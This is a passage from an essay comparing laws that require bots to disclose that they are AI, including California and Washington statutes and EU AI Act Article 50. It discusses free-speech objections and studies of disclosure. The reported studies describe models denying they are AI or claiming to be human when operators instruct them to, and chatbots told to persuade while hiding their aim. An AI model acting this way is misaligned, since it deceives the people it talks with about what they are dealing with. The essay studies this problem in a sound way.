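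The bill lost both the presumption and the platform duties before it passed. In *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot* (Eaves, 2018), Hertzberg said that a duty on platforms "would make it meaningful", but that the companies were resisting. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) thought the legislature had narrowed the bill to avoid a constitutional challenge. Lamo and Calo argued that even a simple duty to disclose could conflict with free speech.

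Hertzberg described the bill as a law against fraud, like the laws against forging checks. He wasn't worried about a bot that answers questions on a company's web page, because he thought people knew it was artificial. That was reasonable for the clumsy chatbots of 2018, but Duplex had already shown that people would not always be able to recognize a bot.

### Two attempts at a broader duty

US Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act in June 2018. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to make social media companies require their users to disclose automated programs that imitate human activity. Hertzberg failed to get a similar responsibility for platforms into his own bill. Feinstein's bill would also have restricted the use of such programs by candidates and political parties. Congress did not pass it in 2018 or when she reintroduced it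 in 2019. It would not have covered the booking bot, since a phone call is not social media.

California's AB 410, a 2025 bill, would have dropped the conditions about selling and voting. The version Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced would have required every bot to disclose what it was before any interaction, answer truthfully when asked, and not try to mislead anyone about its identity. This bill is the closest of these measures to Etzioni's op-ed. Like the op-ed, it placed the duty on the machine, though the committee proposed an amendment to place it on the person using the bot.

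AB 410 still defined a bot as an online account, so it probably wouldn't have covered the restaurant's phone. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy opposed the bill, which shows that support for privacy doesn't guarantee support for disclosure. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 410* (2025) listed the bill as a proposal in April 2026. That September, the legislature's official summary of existing law still described the narrow 2018 ban.

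### The European duty to inform

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to design any system intended to interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The rule applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive them or is selling anything. A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

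The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force a few days earlier, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change this date.

If the booking bot phones a restaurant in Lyon, its provider must have built it to identify itself as AI at the start of the call. The duty falls on the company that supplies the system, so a hotel that only uses a finished bot to book tables for its guests has no obligation under Article 50(1). This is sensible because the provider can build in the announcement once for every customer. It also makes Article 50(1) closer to Walsh's design requirement than to Etzioni's rule, which in practice falls on the operator.

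There are two exceptions. Providers do not have to tell people about the AI when its use is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances. Systems that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crimes are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes. Etzioni's rule has neither exception. Under his wording, a police bot that poses as a buyer of stolen goods would have to disclose that it is a bot, which would make it useless. He objected to systems that entrap people into crimes, but a ban on entrapment would be much narrower than his rule.

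The exception for obvious cases spares people a pointless announcement from a chess program or a talking elevator. It is harder to apply to voice bots. As they become common, a provider could argue that its bot is obvious because a reasonably well-informed waiter expects some callers to be machines. That argument should fail, because if the bots all sound human, the waiter still can't tell which callers are bots.

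### Companion chatbots and repeated reminders

Most of the recent American legislation concerns companion chatbots, which keep up a personal or emotional relationship with their users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 bills on chatbots of all kinds in 37 states this year. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve states require disclosure and a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

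California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Unlike SB 1001, this requirement doesn't depend on the operator's intent. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell that user that the chatbot is AI. As enacted, the law also requires a reminder, at least every three hours of continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law exempts bots that only do customer service, along with some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

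Etzioni's rule doesn't address whether an AI should repeat its disclosure. This matters little in a two-minute phone call, but a companion chatbot may talk with the same teenager every evening for months, and a notice on the first day could have little effect by then. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) reports that in September 2026 California added much heavier duties for operators, who must now assess the risks to children, submit to independent child safety audits and limit by default how long a child can chat. Legislators evidently did not think disclosure was enough to protect children.

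Washington's House Bill 2225 has the strictest honesty rule. It requires providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, whereas several other states require this only for minors. The state can enforce the law through its Consumer Protection Act. A notice alone doesn't prevent such claims, since a chatbot can display "I am an AI" at the top of the screen and still tell the user that it is a human nurse. Washington's ban would not cover every evasion, however. When Walsh asked Apple's assistant Siri in 2015 whether it was a computer, Siri answered that it could "neither confirm nor deny my current existential status", which is not an express claim to be human.

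None of these laws is likely to help the restaurant. Most of them cover only bots that sustain a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", but they exempt business uses and other narrow functions. The laws also require disclosure to the user, and in the booking example the user is the diner, who already knows that a bot is making the call.

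### Customer service chatbots

On 28 September 2026 California's governor signed AB 1609, which covers the kind of bot that Hertzberg had thought too obvious to regulate. It applies from 1 January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). Under the full text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally may not represent that a customer service chatbot is human. If the chatbot is likely to mislead a reasonable person, the business must also disclose that it is artificial in the medium the customer is using, so a bot on the phone has to say it aloud.

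A customer can also ask for a human, and the business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them with one within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. Walsh ended his essay by imagining a recorded message that would announce an AI bot and offer a real person to anyone who pressed 1. AB 1609 comes close to requiring this. The right to a human makes the disclosure more useful, because a customer who learns that the agent is a machine can ask for a person instead.

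Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. These amounts are small for a company of this size unless prosecutors count each misled customer as a separate violation. The exemptions include most hospital communications, consumer reporting agencies and lines that serve only other businesses.

Google is large enough for AB 1609 to apply, but the law probably wouldn't cover its booking bot. The law concerns service to a company's customers, and the restaurant employee is not Google's customer. The diner is a customer, but the definition of "services" excludes those with a free option, so a free booking assistant doesn't seem to count. This reading could be disputed because the disclosure test refers to "a reasonable person" who interacts with the chatbot, not to a customer.

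The result changes when the customer calls the restaurant. From January, a bot that takes reservations for a restaurant chain with $600 million in revenue must identify itself to a Californian caller if it could pass for human. Under this law, an independent restaurant could use the same software without disclosing it.

| Rule | Who has the duty | When it applies | Must the bot that phones the restaurant identify itself? |
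|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni's disclosure rule | The AI system (in practice, its operator) | Always | Yes |
| California SB 1001 | Whoever uses the bot | Online deception meant to sell something or sway a vote | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The provider | Direct interaction with people, unless the AI is obvious | Yes, if it sounds human |
| California SB 243 | The operator of a companion chatbot | A reasonable user would be misled; extra notices for known minors | No |
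| Washington HB 2225 | The operator of a companion chatbot | Notice to users; no express claim to be human | No |
| California AB 1609 | A business with over $500 million in revenue | A customer service chatbot is likely to mislead | Probably not |

California has three disclosure laws, but probably none of them requires the bot to identify itself when it phones a restaurant in San Francisco. One law protects buyers and voters, another protects chatbot users, and the third protects companies' customers. The restaurant employee is in none of these groups. The bot calls her on someone else's behalf, and more people will be in her position as AI agents take over errands.

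Etzioni's rule protects her because it applies no matter who is listening or why. But it also requires announcements that nobody needs and has no exception for legitimate undercover work. Article 50(1) avoids both problems and still covers the call, so it seems the better rule. California could achieve most of what Article 50(1) does by reviving AB 410 and extending its definition of a bot to phone calls.

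## Whether mandatory disclosure is lawful and whether it works

### The free-speech case against a blanket duty

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things (compelled speech) as well as its power to stop them from speaking. New Hampshire could not force drivers to carry the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their license plates, and public schools cannot force pupils to recite the Pledge of Allegiance. A law that makes bots identify themselves doesn't stop anyone from speaking, but it compels the person behind a bot to make a statement they might prefer not to make.

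The government can compel speech if it has a good enough reason and the rule fits that reason closely. Courts are much stricter about political and artistic speech than about commercial speech, where a required statement of fact may only have to be reasonably related to preventing deception. Lamo and Calo therefore think a state could justify requiring bots that sell things to disclose that they are bots, and perhaps bots that campaign in elections too. They object to a duty that covers all bots in all settings, which is what Etzioni proposed.

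Lamo and Calo first object that such a duty fits the harms poorly. It covers harmless bots such as @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posts ideas for magical realist stories. Art of this kind can depend on doubt about whether a person or a program is writing, and an artist who has to remove that doubt can no longer tell the story in the same way. The duty also misses much of the harm that bots do in large numbers. Ten thousand bots that follow a politician make her look popular even if every profile says "bot", because most people see only the total.

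An exception for art would exempt the story bot, but officials would then have to decide what counts as art. The alternative is to list the harmful uses. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University defends California's SB 1001 as a possible template because it covers only bots that deceive people to make a sale or sway a vote. A law that covered every automated account could catch scheduled posts and the voice-to-text programs that some disabled people use to write. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, also expects SB 1001 to survive a challenge. The Supreme Court has upheld laws that make political advertisers identify themselves, and admitting that an account is a bot reveals less than that. But a list of harmful uses leaves gaps, and SB 1001 does not cover the bot that phones a restaurant.

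Lamo and Calo's second objection is that enforcing a disclosure law could unmask anonymous human speakers. Suppose an anonymous account keeps posting the same criticism of a local politician's record in reply to his supporters, and he tells a prosecutor that it is an illegal bot. If a person is writing the posts, she may have to come forward to prove it, and the politician will learn who she is. The Supreme Court protects anonymous political speech, and in 1995 it struck down an Ohio law that required names and addresses on campaign literature. In 2019 an accused person could still show that she was human by holding a conversation. Lamo and Calo expected that bots would eventually converse as well as people, and they now do. One remedy they suggest is for a platform or another third party to certify that an account belongs to a human without revealing which one.

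The European Union's approach avoids much of this problem. Article 50(1) puts the duty on the provider, so a regulator can examine the chatbot as a product without finding out who is behind any particular account. This works when a company sells a finished chatbot, but less well when someone connects a general-purpose language model to a social media account. The developer can't sensibly add "I am a bot" to everything the model writes, since people also use it for essays and computer code. Someone would still have to look for the undisclosed account's owner to stop it.

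Finally, Lamo and Calo fear that disclosure would help others censor. Once every bot carries a label, a platform can easily ban them all, and a foreign government can block those that criticize it. The Knight essay describes how humans could have been silenced too. An early draft of SB 1001 made platforms act on reports of suspected bots, so people could have reported activists they disliked, and platforms often find it easier to remove an account than to investigate it.

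The censorship objection is the weakest of the three. Platforms can ban bots without any disclosure law, and Lamo and Calo concede that courts may not see a First Amendment violation here. The objection also applies mainly to public accounts, because a notice at the start of a phone call doesn't give anyone a searchable list of bots.

### Court rulings on similar laws

American judges have recently ruled on several laws that require other kinds of disclosure, with mixed results. In November 2025, Judge William Martinez blocked a Colorado law that would have made social media companies tell minors about the alleged health effects of their platforms. His *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes these notices as non-commercial. Calvert's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* (2026) explains that Martinez expected the law to fail strict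 scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass, because it was not narrowly tailored.

California did better in March 2026, when Judge Jesus Bernal rejected a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block AB 2013, which makes AI developers publish information about their training data. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Bernal still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could win on the merits, and the case went to the appeals court.

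In September 2026 a federal judge blocked a Montana law against undisclosed AI in political advertisements (Charles 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney 2026) links the ruling to viewpoint discrimination and objects that the state had made criticism part of the offense. California now faces another suit over AB 56, its law on social media warnings (Bilyk 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*).

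None of these laws requires a chatbot to say that it is AI, so the rulings are only indirect evidence. A plain "I am an AI system" notice should be easier to defend than Colorado's, because no operator can dispute that fact, while the effect of social media on children's health is open to argument. The laws on customer service bots and companion chatbots also cover commercial products, and courts accept factual notices more readily in commercial settings. California's reminder to take a break from a companion chatbot looks more vulnerable because it is advice. Etzioni's blanket rule would be the hardest to defend because it also covers political and artistic bots.

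### Whether models admit to being AI

If the restaurant employee becomes suspicious during the call and asks if she is talking to a real person, whether she gets a true answer depends partly on the model and partly on what its operator has told it. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), published in March by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Southampton, tested this on six text models. The researchers combined 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", with 35 system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. They tried every combination ten times on each model, which gave 7,000 answers per model. Only a clear admission counted as disclosure, so evasive jokes and false claims such as "No, I'm Marcus" both counted as failures.

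When the prompt described a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. Giving them a basic role, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, brought most of them below 50%, and an instruction to stay in character lowered the rate further. When the prompt told them not to say they were AI, all six disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of answers. When the researchers put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" in front of prompts that told the models to hide it, the rate still stayed below 25%.

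The study is limited by the age of its models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and the other four (DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 Next and Hume's EVI) also have newer competitors. The researchers asked the question only in English and with no conversation before it.

*RealityTest*, Gausen and Wallbridge's June 2026 follow-up, covered 17 text models and six speech models in five languages. Its questions came from 784 people in 49 countries, who read or heard part of a conversation and chose how to find out whether the other side was human. They asked directly in only 31% of their replies. In other replies, they asked "Are you married?", requested a video call or told the supposed bot to ignore its instructions and give a pancake recipe. In more than a third, they made no clear attempt to find out.

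The researchers then put the direct questions to models playing roles, such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. Text models disclosed between 8% and 92% of the time, and speech models between 10% and 57%. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%, which suggests that training can improve the rate a great deal. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed less often than its older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, at 66% compared with 92%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did.

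Even the best performers disclosed that they were AI in only 3% to 27% of cases after a single instruction to hide it. Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from nearly 90% without a role to below 5%. These figures cover only direct questions, so they probably overstate how often people would find out if they asked in their own way.

Some operators will accidentally deploy AI that doesn't disclose what it is. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports how 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered questions about their knowledge and expertise. With neutral instructions, the models mentioned being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. When they played professionals, the average was 36.2%. On the first question, models playing a neurosurgeon disclosed only 3.8% of the time. An operator who writes "You are a neurosurgeon" may only want expert answers, but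 patients could believe that a surgeon is advising them. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while disclosure with a general instruction to be honest was only 26.2%.

One sentence from the operator can therefore improve disclosure or switch it off, depending on whether the operator is honest. For the booking bot, a fixed announcement at the start of the call would be more reliable than the model's own answer. Gausen and colleagues reply that operators can leave out announcements and labels too. They want developers to train models to acknowledge that they are AI whatever the operator says. This is the compliance reading of Etzioni's responsibility rule on a small scale, since the machine itself would not take part in the deception.

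Their proposal is less demanding than Etzioni's disclosure rule. A model would have to disclose that it is an AI only when asked directly, so people who enjoy role-play could continue without interruption. They would still let it answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which they treat as a question about its role. They acknowledge that this doesn't help people who never think to ask, such as parents who hear a cloned voice of their child in a fake kidnapping call. Those parents would need an unprompted disclosure, which the kidnapper won't provide. Disclosure rules can correct careless operators and deter companies with a reputation to lose, but they offer little protection against criminals.

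### Labels and persuasion

A notice that reaches people may correct a false belief, give them a chance to leave or ask for a human, or put them on guard against manipulation. The evidence is good for some of these purposes and poor for others.

An early field experiment suggested that disclosure sharply reduces sales. In 2019 Xueming Luo and co-authors reported on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient human staff, but purchases fell by about 80% when the chatbots disclosed at the start of the call that they were bots.

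Experiments on political persuasion have found that labeling messages as AI-written has almost no effect. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how much people's opinions moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

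Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested disclosure in live conversations in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot told to argue for a particular position and hide that it was trying to persuade them. One group saw no notice. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

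| What people saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. One likely reason is that they learned nothing new from it, since at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues found no difference between messages labeled as AI and messages labeled as human. People reading an argument may care more about its content than about who wrote it.

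This would also help explain the sales calls. Luo's customers could hang up, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages. Disclosure may have much more effect on whether people listen than on what they think afterward. If so, it works as a way to give people a choice, which supports pairing it with a right to reach a human, as California's AB 1609 does.

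Disclosure can also correct false beliefs where people are in doubt. In a survey of 503 British adults for *RealityTest*, 62.6% said they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. The restaurant employee is in a similar position, and a notice would be news to her in a way that it wasn't to the participants in the persuasion experiment.

The disclosure rule protects people poorly against manipulation. A longer notice telling people what the chatbot was trying to do did work, which supports Hibbard's demand that AI systems disclose their purpose and means. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that this notice reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, and it also made people think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. But they chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and the effect could fade as people get used to such notices.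 A campaign could also lie about its instructions, so the researchers recommend making these disclosures binding and open to audit.

The experiments also matter for the constitutional argument. The Knight essay warns that a label could weaken the speech that carries it, but the experiments suggest that it hardly does. However, a state that defends its law as protection against manipulation would have to explain how a label with no measurable effect on persuasion protects anyone. A better argument would be that people are entitled to know what they are talking to, whether or not knowing changes their minds.

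### Reminders to users of companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots are also meant to keep users from becoming too attached to the chatbot or too easily led by it. These users already know they are talking to AI, so a reminder can help only by making that knowledge affect them more.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar disclosure. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side whatever they had done. Some saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Compared with no banner, it made no detectable difference to their trust in the chatbot, their belief that they were in the right or their willingness to apologize and make amends.

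Other participants saw a stronger warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less and were less inclined to use it again, but remained just as convinced that they were right. Even a warning about damage to relationships and well-being didn't change that. The experiment counts against the idea that a reminder makes people judge a chatbot's advice more critically. It is weaker evidence about attachment, because each person had only one eight-turn conversation rather than months of companionship.

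Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could even do harm. They worry that reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

They also question the assumption that people get attached because they forget what they are talking to. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that some users confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them or tell the whole school. Milwaukee radio station WUWM (2026) reports their concern that a reminder could therefore encourage more intimate confessions, which lack the legal protection of a talk with a doctor or lawyer. The disclosure rule would then undermine the confidentiality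 rule by prompting people to share secrets that a company can store and, as with Character.AI, try to sell.

This argument is plausible, but no experiment backs it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo still think reminders may be useful in some contexts if the wording and timing are right. They want researchers to find the best phrasing and measure how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026). California already requires reminders for minors.
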